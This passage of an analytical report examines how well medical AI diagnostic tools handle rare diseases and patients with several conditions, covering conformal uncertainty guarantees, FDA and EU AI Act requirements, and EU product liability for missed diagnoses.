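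Across 15 studies, Nguyen and colleagues found that language-model systems ranked the correct rare disease first in an average of 43.3% of cases. Accuracy ranged from 52.0% on one widely used collection of patients to 21.7% on another with more ultra-rare diseases. One model with extra training was right for 47.6% of patients whose disease had appeared in that training and 7.0% of the others. A retrieval system did better on the unseen diseases, at 13.8%. Adding genetic sequencing data raised another system's accuracy from 57.2% to 69.1%, which again suggests that using different kinds of evidence is valuable.

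Models are less accurate on ordinary hospital notes. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), by Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, tested five open models on 192 confirmed rare diagnoses from the notes of 145 patients. The best model listed the right disease first in 20% of cases and among its top ten in 40%.

Most of these models are weak by late-2026 standards, and newer ones will probably score higher. But a higher score would not be enough to show that a model handles rare conditions well, because test patients often come from published case reports, which are probably also in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result in their review at high risk of bias, usually for this reason, and found no study that had followed new patients in a clinic.

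### Registries, synthetic cases and referral

Pooled registries are the most direct remedy for small numbers. A programme that screens 10,000 people a year would need almost 12 years to find 59 patients with the rare form, whereas 12 such programmes could find them in one year. The pooled cases will come from different scanners and populations, so a threshold that is right for the pool may be wrong for one hospital. Registries also contain only diagnosed patients. If doctors often overlook cases that look like healthy tissue, the registry will have too few of them, and a classifier tested on it will seem more accurate than it is.

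Synthetic cases, such as computer-generated scans, can add variety to the training data. A generator trained on five scans can change a tumour's position or brightness, but it has no information about how the disease looks in a sixth patient. Synthetic scans should therefore not count towards the 19 cases for calibration or the 59 for testing, since both calculations assume cases drawn from the same population as future patients.

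With routine referral, the software does not need to recognise the rare condition. A clinic can send patients to a specialist if their symptoms persist after a negative result, however confident the software is. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more active approach, in which language-model agents search a hospital's entire health records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease and could benefit from genetic sequencing. This search can reach patients whom no doctor has thought to refer, but only if their records contain enough clues.

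Screening is harder because most participants have no symptoms to trigger a referral. Re-examining a random tenth of the 9,415 people the classifier cleared would, on average, find one of the ten missed patients and 0.3 of the three with the rare form. A blood test for all 9,415 could find all ten, at about 940 tests per patient found. If each test cost €20, that would be roughly €19,000 per patient, excluding follow-up of any false alarms.

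## Patients with several diseases

Heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes are each common, but few people have all three. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each condition affects 5% of people, independently of the others, a data set of 10,000 people will contain about 500 cases of each condition, 25 of each pair and one of each group of three. Real diseases tend to cluster, so some combinations are much more common than this and others are even rarer.

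Patients with several diseases are increasingly common in ordinary practice. *Scoping review of the use of multimorbidity variables* cites UK data in which the share of cardiovascular patients with five or more other conditions rose from 6% in 2000 to 24% in 2014.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each disease helps with rare diseases but is not enough for patients with several diseases. The threshold for pneumonia is right on average for people with pneumonia, most of whom may have healthy hearts, so it can still be wrong for those who also have heart failure.

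### One disease can hide or imitate another

*Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* notes that scars from an old inflammation can mask a new abnormality on a chest X-ray. One disease can also look like another. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* describes a 71-year-old man with fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Four commercial AI tools all misclassified it as airspace disease, in which fluid or infection fills the air spaces in the lungs, so comparing the tools' answers would not have exposed the error.

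Kidney disease can change the signs of sepsis. Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, is 2.5 mg/dL, about twice the upper limit of normal. In most patients, this would suggest an infection had begun to damage the organs. But she has had chronic kidney disease for years, and her creatinine was also 2.5 last month, a result that only her family doctor has.

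Two definitions of sepsis can classify the same patient differently if her creatinine is usually high, for example 2.5 mg/dL. Sepsis-3, an international definition, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. Her usual creatinine scores two points, so if researchers assume that she started from zero, she counts as a sepsis case once a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, designed for US surveillance, would exclude her because it requires a sharper change, such as a doubling of creatinine. It could also miss a serious rise from 2.5 to 4, which is not a doubling.

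Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, trained ten networks on each of two definitions of sepsis and combined them into an ensemble with a calibrated output. Only 52% of the patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition also met the other one. Underlying kidney, liver and clotting disorders were more common among patients who met only Sepsis-3.

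| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.7% | 80.0% | 35.9% |
| With liver disease | 83.9% | 70.4% | 35.1% |
| With bleeding or clotting disorders | 90.3% | 52.8% | 45.2% |
| With kidney disease | 89.8% | 47.9% | 22.9% |

By these figures, the ensemble flags about 58 of every 100 patients with kidney disease, of whom 13 have sepsis. It flags about 28 of every 100 patients overall. The true figures for kidney disease may be worse, because this comparison left out all patients who met only one of the two definitions.

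The networks received test results from a single day and no medical history, so they could not distinguish a creatinine of 2.5 that had been stable for years from one that had doubled in a week. An earlier blood test from the same patient might resolve this uncertainty, but more single-day records would not.

### Ten tools side by side

Suppose a hospital runs ten tools, each for a different disease, and each is right for 95% of patients. If their errors are independent, all ten are right for about 60% of patients (0.95¹⁰).

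Correlated errors make redundant components less effective, but they increase the share of patients for whom all ten tools are right, because the errors are concentrated in fewer patients. If each tool is wrong for 5% of patients, the average is half an error per patient, however the errors are distributed. If all ten tools always fail together, 95% of patients get ten right answers. If no two tools ever fail on the same patient, only 50% do.

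Correlation between the tools' errors does not help the patients who receive those errors. Suppose one patient in five has several diseases and every tool makes more errors on these patients, but the errors are otherwise independent.

| Patients | Each tool is right | All ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with few diseases | 98% | 82% |
| 20% with several diseases | 83% | 16% |
| Everyone | 95% | 68% |

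The overall figure is better than the 60% that independent errors would give, but five out of six patients with several diseases get at least one wrong answer.

The hospital could require a lower error rate from each tool. *Knowing what you know* (2020) states that if each of K answers has an error rate of at most α, all K are right with probability at least 1 − Kα. So if ten tools are each right for 99.5% of patients, all ten are right for at least 95% of patients, however their errors correlate.

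Suppose the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, and a single threshold classifies 95% of each group correctly. To be wrong for only 0.5% of each group, the tool needs two thresholds and must return "unsure" for scores between them, which happens for about 23% of people. With ten such tools, a patient would get 2.3 "unsure" answers on average. If the tools' scores were independent, only 7% of patients would get ten definite answers, and raising an alarm for every "unsure" would increase the share of people with none of the ten diseases who get at least one false alarm from 40% to 93%.

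*Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (Hui, 2025) reports a similar drawback with 11 labels for the position of tubes and catheters. Hui set a 99% target for detecting dangerous positions and 90% for everything else. Coverage for the dangerous positions reached 99.3%, but only 9.5% of the 2,958 test images got a definite answer on every label, and 90.4% needed a specialist. The software cleared no image as entirely normal. A better classifier would leave fewer doubtful labels, and Hui's performed much worse than the best one for the same task.

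Even one tool can raise too many alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found a great many alerts, few of which were correct. Each additional tool would add alerts of its own.

### Three guarantees for a list of diagnoses

A multi-label model predicts several diagnoses at once. *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty* (2024) describes two standard approaches. The first predicts separately whether each disease is present. The second treats every combination of diseases as its own class, but 20 diseases have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and most would have no calibration cases.

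Conformal methods can give such a model three different guarantees. If Y is the set of diseases the patient has and C is the list the software gives, they are:

- per-disease coverage: for each disease, P(the answer includes the truth) ≥ 1 − α
- coverage of the whole combination: P(the answers for all diseases include the truth) ≥ 1 − α
- control of the share missed: average of (diseases in Y but not in C) / (diseases in Y) ≤ α

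*Knowing what you know* makes whole-combination coverage practical by using two lists. The inner list contains only diseases the patient has, and the outer list contains every disease the patient may have. With a 90% target, both lists are correct for at least 90% of patients. For example, the inner list might be "heart failure" and the outer list "heart failure, pneumonia, emphysema". Two lists cannot express every kind of doubt, such as when a patient has either pneumonia or heart failure but not both. The inner list is then empty and the outer list contains both diseases, which also allows for the patient having both or neither.

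Conformal risk control limits the share of diagnoses missed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the yes-or-no error of ordinary conformal prediction with any bounded loss that cannot grow as the list gets longer. The share of diseases missed qualifies. The software lists each disease whose probability reaches a threshold, and the developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

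(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ is the share of calibration patient i's diseases that the list leaves out. The added 1 counts the new patient as a complete miss, which is the worst case. If the new patient is exchangeable with the others, the average share missed is then at most α.

With 99 calibration patients and a 10% target, the losses can add up to at most 9. The software could reach that total by missing the only disease of nine patients, or by missing one of four diseases in each of 36 patients, since 36 × ¼ is also 9. In the second case, more than a third of the calibration patients would have an undetected disease, and the software would still meet its target.

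| Guarantee at 90% | What it promises a patient with several diseases | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Per-disease coverage | For any one disease, the answer includes the truth for at least 90% of patients | With ten diseases, every patient could have one wrong answer |
| Whole combination | All the answers include the truth for at least 90% of patients | Many of the answers may be "unsure" |
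| Share missed | The lists miss at most 10% of a patient's diseases on average | This patient's list may lack a disease, and false alarms have no limit |

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) found on photographs that covering every true label takes longer lists than covering a share of them.

All three promises also hold only on average across patients. If the lists miss on average 5% of a patient's diseases among the 80% of patients with few diseases, and 30% among the other 20%, the overall average is 10%. Premise 2, that the stated confidence holds for the patient at hand, can therefore fail for patients with several diseases, whom errors could harm most. A developer could calibrate separately for patients with several known diseases, if there are enough of them. The share of diseases missed also counts an overlooked cancer the same as an overlooked old fracture,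 unless the developer gives the cancer more weight.

### Results on medical images

Conformal risk control works well for a single kind of finding. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed in images of the gut and measured 9.9%. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) reports a sensitivity of 91.35% for lung nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan.

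Lists of many diagnoses have so far been much less useful. In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chest X-rays with 14 possible labels, calibrating it on 202 images.

| Share of true labels missed | Average length of the list |
|---|---|
| 9.3% | 11.6 of 14 labels |
| 31.8% | 8.5 |
| 43.4% | 7.3 |
| 49.8% | 4.5 |

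The test images had only 2.8 true labels on average, so a list of 11.6 labels would tell a doctor very little. Banerjee and colleagues chose a 45% limit, partly because the results were stable around it. On 500 test images, the lists missed 43.1%, so the guarantee held, but it is far too weak for a hospital.

The guarantee also covers only the list, not the decisions made from it. Two language models each acted as the doctor and decided which listed diseases were present, using written arguments for and against each one. Nine test patients had a collapsed lung, and the lists included it for eight of them, but both models rejected the diagnosis in all eight cases. Real doctors might do better, but the study did not test any.

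A written radiology report is a harder case, because one report covers every finding. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to judge 970 machine-written reports, ten for each of 97 X-ray studies. The radiologists found 39.4% of them clinically acceptable, and also rejected 30 of the 97 original human reports. The researchers then tested two methods of choosing a set of reports for each patient, aiming for at least one acceptable report in 70% of the sets. One method kept about five of the ten candidates and fell slightly short of the target, at 67% to 68%. The other exceeded the target but kept nearly all ten. With either method, a doctor would have to read about five or more reports without knowing which, if any, was acceptable.

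Those sets relied on an automatic judge of report quality for calibration, and its scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgements. Kontogeorgis and colleagues stress that a conformal guarantee applies to the loss the developer defined, which may not match clinical safety.

### Accuracy as the number of diseases rises

The study described in RSNA's article, led by Louis Plesner, tested the four commercial tools on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients at four Danish hospitals. The tools' specificity was lower on X-rays with many findings.

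| Condition the tool looks for | Specificity, no findings or one | Specificity, four or more findings |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 85% to 96% | 27% to 69% |
| Fluid around the lung | 95% to 100% | 65% to 92% |
| Collapsed lung | 99% to 100% | 96% to 99% |

The tools performed worst on airspace disease, which many other conditions resemble. Plesner told RSNA that most studies test whether AI can detect a single disease, which is much easier than real practice. The tools date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may perform better.

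Risk calculators show a similar decline. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested QRISK3, which doctors in England use to decide whom to offer statins. They grouped almost a million people by the Charlson index, a weighted count of serious diseases. The C-statistic, a version of the AUROC for events over time, fell from 0.861 in women with a score of zero to 0.754 in those with three or more, and from 0.824 to 0.695 in men. Age explains part of this, since most people with many diseases are old, and a calculator that relies heavily on age is less able to distinguish between people of similar age.

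QRISK3 also overestimated the risk for people with several diseases. Someone who dies of cancer cannot have a heart attack later, but QRISK3 does not account for this. Livingstone and colleagues built a model that accounts for deaths from other causes and includes the Charlson index. Its predicted risks were closer to the observed ones, but it ranked people with several diseases no better than QRISK3 did.

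A score designed for patients with several diseases may still perform worse in a new population. The Cambridge Multimorbidity Score predicted deaths with a C-statistic of 0.82 in the population used to develop it. *Implementation and external validation of the Cambridge Multimorbidity Score* reported a C-statistic of 0.65 in another UK population, with generally poor calibration.

None of these studies tested whether an uncertainty score rises along with the errors. This gap is serious because premise 1 could still hold even if accuracy fell, provided the system also became less certain. Researchers could check by grouping existing test patients by number of diseases, then measuring coverage and the error-ranking AUROC in each group.

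### Patients whom studies leave out

Treatment trials have long excluded people with several diseases. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of 305 trials, half of which excluded more than three-quarters of people with the condition under study, for various reasons. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* reports that more than three-quarters of the trials for chronic conditions registered in 2014 and 2015 excluded patients with several diseases.

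Readers often cannot tell how many patients with several diseases a trial excluded. *Self-management interventions in patients with long-term conditions* found that 60% of trials excluded such patients, but only 21% of the papers gave the number excluded.

These trials tested treatments, so they do not measure how many such patients are missing from AI data sets. They matter to AI because software that recommends treatments may follow guidelines based on them. Developers can also exclude these patients without an explicit rule, as when Chaganti and colleagues compared groups using only patients with undisputed labels. In either case premise 5 is in doubt, because the evidence does not cover some of the people on whom hospitals will use the system.

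### When the tools disagree

Two tools can disagree even about one disease. Accounting for deaths from other causes put 21% to 69% of women in a lower risk category than QRISK3 did, depending on their original category, and up to 10% in a higher one. A woman could therefore qualify for statins under one calculator but not the other.

Tools for different diseases can conflict even when both are right. Suppose one tool gives a patient a 70% chance of sepsis and recommends fluids, while another gives a 60% chance of worsening heart failure and recommends a drug that removes fluid. The best treatment depends on the chance that the patient has both, which neither tool calculates and which could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. A model that predicts combinations of diseases could narrow that range, but it would need training data from enough patients with both conditions.

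The doctor usually has to reconcile the tools' advice, with no more information about the combination of diseases than the tools had. A language model that read the patient's whole record could do some of the reconciling. It would also become a shared point of failure, since one misread entry could distort its assessment of every tool.

Safety engineers can analyse a combination of diseases in advance. Ozturk (2025), in *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, built a safety case for software that predicts heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes, and used the identified hazards to guide the software's design. The analysis took a doctoral thesis for one pair of conditions, and twenty conditions form 190 pairs. A hospital could start with the pairs most common among its patients and record how often its tools give conflicting advice, which none of these studies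 measured.

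## What regulators and liability law ask for

Regulators in the United States and Europe want makers of AI medical devices to describe the patients in their tests, including those with several diseases. They seldom require proof that a device works for each group of patients. If a device injures someone, liability law determines who pays.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what makers should submit when they apply to market an AI device. It was still a draft in early October 2026, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finalising it on the B-list, for work to be done as resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it has since become one of the agency's top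 priorities for the following 12 months.

| Subject | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of outputs | Give reviewers information about it, for example from studies that repeat a measurement |
| Calibration | Explain any calibration of the model's output |
| Ensembles | Describe any ensemble method, ideally with a diagram of how the models' outputs combine |
| Comorbidities (other diseases a patient has) | Describe them in the test data where known, and analyse results by group |
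| Subgroups | Report performance by sex, age, race, disease variables, hospital and equipment |

A repeatability study measures the same patient several times and records how much the output varies. It does not compare the output with the true diagnosis, so it does not test premise 1, that errors get higher uncertainty than correct answers. A classifier that gave the three confidently missed patients in the screening example a score near zero every time would do very well in such a study. Similarly, a reviewer cannot learn from a description of an ensemble how often its members fail together.

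The FDA warns that good results in some subgroups can hide poor results in others. If a maker claims that its device works for a particular subgroup, the agency wants a study large enough to support that claim statistically. Without such a claim, the subgroup can be smaller, although the maker should try to include enough patients for meaningful results. Makers can therefore avoid the larger study by claiming nothing about rare forms or combinations of diseases.

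This leniency is reasonable because testing the rare form properly would mean screening more than 100,000 people, which few makers could do for every subgroup. But the resulting figures can be almost uninformative. If a classifier finds two of five patients with the rare form, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 5% to 85%.

The FDA also suggests telling users when the training data contained only a few patients with a rare presentation of a disease. Users could then be careful when the model suggests that presentation. In the screening example, however, the classifier misses the disease, so the doctor would never see a note attached to positive results.

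The draft gives better guidance on systems that refuse difficult cases. The FDA describes two hypothetical apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app will seem more accurate if the rejected photographs were just hard to classify. The agency recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected case as an error. Under that analysis, the IDx-DR retinopathy trial would probably have just missed its sensitivity target.

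### The 2026 discussion paper on generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can take open-ended questions and give varying answers. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

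The two axes of the paper's risk framework are how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples, which fit into a small grid.

| | Less severe harm | More severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs or advises | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
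| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Neither axis measures how often the software is wrong. A competency assessment, loosely modelled on how physicians qualify, would provide evidence of that. Its first part, benchmarking, consists of standard tests of safety, clinical skill and performance under varied conditions. Its second part, clinical confirmation, ranges from tests on old patient data to prospective studies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm WSGR stresses that the FDA would assess the finished device, since its prompts, safeguards and user interface can all change how the underlying model performs.

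One of the ten benchmark elements covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to a clinician. According to Innolitics, false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure, and another element penalises excessive refusal. This is closer to premise 1 than the repeatability studies in the 2025 draft are. The subgroup element covers demographics, dialects, accents and literacy, but Innolitics' summary of it does not mention patients with several diseases.

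The most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. "Uncertainty" here means doubt about the device's overall benefits and risks, not about a single output. Monitoring could involve repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance.

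Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is reasonable for devices built on models that an outside supplier keeps updating.

But monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them, and it may miss the rare ones. If clinicians in the screening example reviewed a random 1% of the 9,415 people whom the classifier cleared, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten missed patients and about a 3% chance of seeing any of the three confidently missed ones. They would then have to recognise the disease on a scan that looks healthy. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of the monitoring. Premise 4 would then apply to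 the monitor, which might fail on the same cases as the device.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, whose advice varies widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but recommends refining them and excluding software that is not legally a medical device. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, although Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is a priority for the coming year.

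The FDA decides case by case. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a narrow product that works under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol operates behind it, much like the fixed limits engineers place around learned components in cars.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, which covers most diagnostic software. The duties closest to the safety argument are the following:

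| Subject | What the Act requires of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | An "appropriate" level throughout the system's life, stated in the instructions |
| Robustness | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Redundancy | Nothing specific, but the Act names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness |
| Human oversight | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
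| Data | Training and test data that are sufficiently representative for the intended use |
| Records | Automatic logs of events that help to identify risks |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for medical devices and does not require an uncertainty score for each output. Makers who choose redundancy do not have to show that their components fail independently. Its oversight rule concerns what people are able to do, whereas premise 3 requires them to handle deferred cases better than the system would. The Act requires a second human check only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

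These duties were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing the law so that most of them would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime. It requires software to perform reliably and makers to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. Makers must control risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and finally through warnings about the risks that remain.

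### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm.

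A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. This last requirement could apply to a monitor sold to catch another system's errors.

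Patients rarely have access to a maker's test results. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
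- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

If a claimant proves a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. In technically complex cases where proof would still be excessively difficult after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. Makers can rebut all these presumptions.

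Suppose the screening software clears a woman with the rare form, and doctors diagnose her two years later. She could seek the maker's subgroup results and learn that the maker had tested the software on only five patients like her, and that it had missed three of them. It is unclear whether this makes the software defective, because no screening test finds everyone and the public does not expect it to. She would also have to link the missed diagnosis to her injury, for example by showing that earlier treatment would probably have helped. She would have more time than most claimants, because the usual ten-year limit on claims rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

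The Directive covers makers, importers and some other businesses in the supply chain. National law still governs negligence claims against doctors.

### Could an uncertainty score protect the maker?

A maker might hope that showing uncertainty will reduce its liability, because the score warns the clinician. The argument has four premises, lettered here to keep them apart from the premises of the safety argument:

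| Premise | Settled law | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A. A missing warning can make a maker liable | True in the US and the EU | None of importance |
| B. An uncertainty score is an adequate warning | Courts look at whether a warning is adequate, not merely whether it exists | Whether "61% confident" would be adequate |
| C. Warning the clinician is enough | Most US states accept this for prescription drugs and devices | Whether they would accept it for diagnostic AI |
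| D. Responsibility then passes to the clinician | Not in the EU if the product is defective, since a third party's mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the patient | How US juries would divide the blame |

Premise A is sound but of limited help to a maker, because failure to warn is only one ground for a claim. American patients can also argue that a product's design was unsafe. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, requires a safer design where one is reasonably available and a warning would leave significant risk. The EU Directive's preamble similarly explains that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The FDA also cautions that disclosing a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

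FDA permission to sell a device usually does not rule out liability for harm the device causes. Most AI devices reach the US market through a route that requires similarity to an existing device, and the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* left manufacturers of such devices open to many state-law claims. Its 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* gave much stronger protection to manufacturers of the few devices that go through full premarket approval.

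Premise B is more plausible for a score than for a general warning in a manual, because the score concerns one patient and arrives when the clinician has to decide. But warnings lose value when they are frequent. When doctors re-examined the 500 most uncertain people whom the screening ensemble had cleared, seven had the disease. A court might ask whether a busy doctor could reasonably have known which of the 500 warnings mattered.

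Premise C fails where there is no clinician to warn, as with retinal screening software that issues its own result. It is also weaker if the clinician cannot check the output.

The doubt about premise D is partly factual. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians omitted needed treatments more often when they saw that the AI had deferred than when they had no AI. A patient's lawyer could argue that a maker who knew of this result should have foreseen that a deferral message alone would not prevent harm.

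The argument also depends on the uncertainty score being high when the software is wrong. For the three patients it confidently missed, the software would give an assurance instead of a warning. That could increase the maker's liability if its marketing presented an average as a promise to each patient, as some research papers on conformal prediction have done. US law can treat a specific factual claim about a product as a warranty, but how courts would apply that to a confidence figure is conjecture.

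### When the warning becomes evidence

A stored warning can also help an injured patient's legal claim. Suppose the software marks a scan "low confidence, review advised" at 10:42, and a doctor discharges the patient at 10:44. The log would be strong evidence that the doctor had notice of the danger. It would not prove negligence by itself, since the doctor may have looked carefully and made a reasonable mistake.

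The maker's own records could be more damaging. If thousands of logs show that the software's predictions are uncertain for patients with kidney disease, and the maker neither improves the software nor restricts its use, a US claimant can use the logs to show that the maker knew of the problem. In serious cases, many states allow punitive damages for consciously disregarding a danger.

A maker's knowledge of a defect matters less in the EU because product liability there does not depend on fault. But makers can often defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. Logs showing a pattern of failures would weaken that defence for software the maker still updates.

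Avoiding uncertainty records may not protect makers from liability. A claimant could argue that a product that doesn't record uncertainty was less safe than its competitors, and withholding existing records can lead a European court to presume a defect. The AI Act will also require logs, but it does not specify that they must include uncertainty scores. Logs must be kept for at least six months, so the record of a missed screening result could be deleted before symptoms appear.

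Error rates can also help the defence, as they did in the mock trials that Bettelheim described. But those jurors saw a general error rate, not a warning about the specific patient, and the defendant was the doctor rather than the maker. A warning that the doctor had ignored might hurt the defence.

The maker's position is probably strongest when the score triggers a safeguard, such as holding an uncertain result until a second doctor reads the scan. The log would then record both the maker's knowledge of the risk and its attempt to prevent the harm. The maker would still need evidence that the second reading catches errors, and it would have no record of such an attempt for patients whom the software confidently cleared.
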